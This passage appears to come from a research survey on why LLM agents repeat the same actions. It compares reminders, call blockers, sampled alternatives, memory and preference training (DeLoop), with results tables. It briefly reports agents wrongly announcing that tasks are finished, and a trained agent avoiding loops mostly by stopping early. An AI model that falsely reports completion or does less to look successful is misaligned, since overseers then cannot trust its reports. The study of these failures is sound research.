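A harness can also change $q$ by putting something new into the window. In the lockbox puzzle, even false information helped. Zenkri and Brock ran that experiment after getting an odd result with a real robot. The robot arm moved the parts of a physical lockbox, and OpenAI's o1 chose which part to move based on photographs, photographs with depth information, or an exact written description of every part's position.

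o1 solved 80% of the puzzles both in ten trials with photographs and in ten with the exact description. It needed 11 steps to reach that rate with photographs and 15 with the description, even though it misread the outcome of about 22% of its moves in the photographs and only 5% in the description. Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings helped by breaking up repetition, so they gave GPT-4o false reports in the simulation. Across all the noise levels there, more looping went with less success (a correlation of −0.69).

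Misreadings can't fully explain the robot's results. With depth information, o1 made more of them than with plain photographs (27%) but was slower. There were also only ten trials of each kind. Zenkri and Brock warn that the gain from noise doesn't mean better reasoning, and one of their comparisons supports this. A simple strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles succeeded in every trial using the exact description, so accurate observations don't harm a solver that uses them well.

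A developer can change the input without misleading the agent, for example by adding a reminder. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) tested this on 90 software bugs with three models. When their program, ToolPulse, detected one of several kinds of unproductive behaviour, such as the same call three times in a row, it added a message to the next tool result. The message was a short reminder, a reminder with general guidance, a reminder in a structured format, or advice from a second model.

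Repeated calls occurred in only 34 of the 1,080 runs with reminders. They triggered 164 messages, and the agent changed its action immediately after 80 of them. But in 60 of those 80 cases, it started repeating itself again later in the same task. A message may therefore raise $q$ for a step or two without changing the tendency that caused the loop.

Short reminders worked best when all kinds of behaviour were counted together. The agent made a useful change after 67.8% of them, compared with 52.6% to 59.2% of the more elaborate messages. These figures don't show how many agents would have changed course anyway. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row on three occasions, and each time it did something else next without a reminder.

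Reminders can also interrupt a sensible recovery. In one pilot task, a testing package was missing. The agent without reminders installed it, while the agent with reminders first tried to write code that avoided the package and went back to installing it only after more failures.

Telling a small model that it is stuck often has little effect. Lee and Choi told Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B that it was stuck, listed the actions to avoid and suggested a new direction. It still repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of the interventions ended in failure. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's loop rate barely changed, going from 57.3% to 58.7% with a reminder and to 55.3% with Reflexion, a method in which the model criticises its own progress.

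Stronger models may respond better to warnings. Lee and Choi adapted theirs from *VLAA-GUI* (2026), which tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of failed tasks that contained loops fell three points from 12.1%, and the share of steps spent in loops fell from 3.2% to 2.1%. With Gemini 3 Flash, loop control raised the success rate by 4.24 points within 50 steps. Even without the warning, loops were much rarer in Claude Sonnet 4.6 than in Qwen3-8B, though the tasks and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison.

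### Refusing the repeated action

A harness can also block repeated calls. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 46.7%, but the second figure counts blocked calls as loops. If we count only the calls that ran, the rate was 5.7%.

The blocker stopped repeated calls from running, but the agent still tried to make them. It proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it. It also used nearly as many steps (14.7 with the blocker, 15.0 without) and solved about the same share of tasks (25.3% and 25.1%).

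A blocker that stops every repeated call also stops some useful ones. In about 30% of the untrained agent's repeats, the second call returned something new. The library agent, for instance, has to press Continue again after ticking the declaration.

Lee and Choi give the model more chances to find an alternative. Once it has confirmed that it is stuck, it samples four more actions from the same screen. The harness removes any that match the loop, and the model chooses among the rest. If each sample had an independent 10% chance of scrolling, at least one of four would scroll with probability

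$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%.$$

The method needs samples that differ, and they usually did. Across 2,496 loop events, all four samples were different in 47.7% and all the same in 8.4%. In one event, the agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, while another sample from the same moment typed the web address directly. But the samples often differed only in detail. In 84% of events, all four were the same type of action, such as clicks in different places.

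This, together with a check on whether the agent had finished, raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 35.3% to 38.8% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Sampling several candidates at every step lowered the success rate to 23.5%, and many more runs reached the step limit. Extra candidates seem to help an agent when it is stuck but distract it when it is making progress.

### Better records

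Chen and colleagues got disappointing results from adding records of past actions to their summaries, though such records should help an agent that forgets what it has tried. The loop rate was 57.3% with the ordinary summary. It fell to 52.0% with a trace of every call and to 54.0% with a warning about past actions, but rose to 62.7% with a ledger of actions already tried.

These are mostly single runs of 300 tasks, so the differences among them may not mean much. But none of the lists brought the loop rate close to the 29.0% of an agent with its complete history. One possible reason is that a list repeats the wording of old calls, which can encourage the model to copy them. Describing failures without quoting the calls or occasionally clearing part of the history might avoid this. Cutting the history from 12 rounds to six gave a loop rate of 37.0%, lower than any of the lists, though the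 cut happened in only 44% of runs.

Retrieval, which stores older steps outside the context window and looks them up when needed, did better, with a loop rate of 42.7% and a success rate of 27.7%. It can show the model the records relevant to its current choice instead of everything it has tried.

### Training on the agent's own recoveries

Since the agent often repeated calls even when it could see them, Chen and colleagues changed the model itself. Their method, DeLoop, builds its training data from the agent's own runs. It takes each looping action $a_t$ and searches later in the same run for the first action that isn't a looping action and isn't the same call:

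$$t' = \min\{u > t : s_u = 0,\ \kappa(a_u) \neq \kappa(a_t)\}$$

$s_u$ is 0 if step $u$ is not a looping action, and $\kappa$ removes formatting differences between calls. The two actions form a preference pair for $x$, the history just before the looping action, with the looping action $y^-$ as the rejected answer and the later action $y^+$ as the chosen one.

For the agent that counted clusters of servers, DeLoop pairs the repeated search, as the rejected action, with the agent's own later decision to mark the server as visited, as the preferred one. The model learns to mark the server immediately instead of repeating the search. If an agent never recovers from a loop, that loop yields no pair.

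Nobody has to judge whether the agent solved its task, and 82.6% of the pairs came from failed runs. Training then uses direct preference optimization, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than the original did.

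Training Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs of chosen and rejected actions lowered its loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%. Both actions in each pair contributed to the drop. Training the model just to imitate the chosen actions lowered the rate only to 37.7%. Keeping the rejected actions but replacing each chosen action with a random one from the agent's history lowered it only to 41.9%.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for every looping step also worked well, with a loop rate of 15.0%. The rate was 47.3% when the model instead received a single reward at the end of each run, probably because that reward doesn't show which step was at fault.

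*ReflectPO* (2026) describes a training method in which an outside model helps a stuck agent. The model reads the repeated steps and what led up to them, then writes a hint about what to inspect, change or try. The harness adds the hint to the latest tool result.

### Ending repetition and finishing the task

The CodeGym results show how loosely the two goals can be connected. All the figures below are for Qwen3-8B with a compressed history.

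| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Duplicate blocker (refused calls count) | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Reflexion | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Records of past actions | 52.0–62.7% | 23.3–25.0% | 14.1–15.5 |
| Retrieval memory | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
| Penalty in reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
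| DeLoop, with extra pairs from other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |
| DeLoop, with pairs from other environments only | 55.3% | 31.3% | 15.1 |

DeLoop removed about 90% of the looping runs but raised success by less than one point. Using only pairs from other environments left the agent looping almost as often as before, though it solved more tasks than with any other remedy in the table.

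The number of steps may help explain why DeLoop's success rate barely moved. Chen and colleagues froze 250 moments at which an agent had looped and looked at what the model did next, before and after training. After training, it repeated the looping action in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%, but it chose the recorded recovery no more often than before (19.2% against 20.8%). It declared the task finished in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

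An agent can always avoid repeating itself by doing less. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can do for a given amount of looping. Let $\delta$ be the lowest chance that an action is a repeat, given what the agent can see, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average number of looping actions per task. Then the average number of working actions after the first compression is at most $\varepsilon/\delta$. For example, if every action has at least a 25% chance of being a repeat, an agent that averages half a looping action per task can average at most two working actions after the first compression. To do more work without more loops, it has to get better at recognising repeats.

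DeLoop seems to have improved this too. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, 29.2% contained a loop after training, compared with 69.1% before, although runs of that length may have come from different tasks before and after. The trained agent also lost little by stopping early. On 164 tasks where it answered within about four steps on average, it solved 30.1%, the same as the untrained agent, which took 13 steps, so the extra steps apparently didn't help. Harsher training settings went too far. One cut loops to 0.7% of runs and the average run to 1.6 steps, but success fell to 19.3%.

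Larger models gained more from the same method.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, this recovered most of the nine points it had lost to compression. A plausible reason for the difference is that a stronger model chooses better actions once it is out of the loop. Suppose half of all runs get stuck, and a remedy raises the share of these that escape from 30% to 90%, which frees an additional 30% of all runs. If the freed agents solve their tasks 10% of the time, the overall success rate rises by 3 points, compared with 15 points if they solve them half the time.

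Breaking a loop can also lead to a different failure. When Lee and Choi used only their loop recovery, agents looped far less, but more of them wrongly announced that they had finished. Lee and Choi then added a second check: when an agent says it is done, the harness samples four more actions and accepts the claim only if all four agree. With OpenCUA-7B, a model that seldom loops but often stops too early, this check alone cut false finishes from about 241 to 172 per 361 tasks and raised success from 26.1% to 30.6%. But the number of runs that reached the step limit rose from 19 to 65.

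On the software bugs, the agents often changed their behaviour after a message but fixed hardly any more of them. They fixed 101 out of 270 without ToolPulse and between 99 and 105 with it, depending on the type of message. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that has stopped repeating itself still has to find the cause of the bug and write a correct fix.
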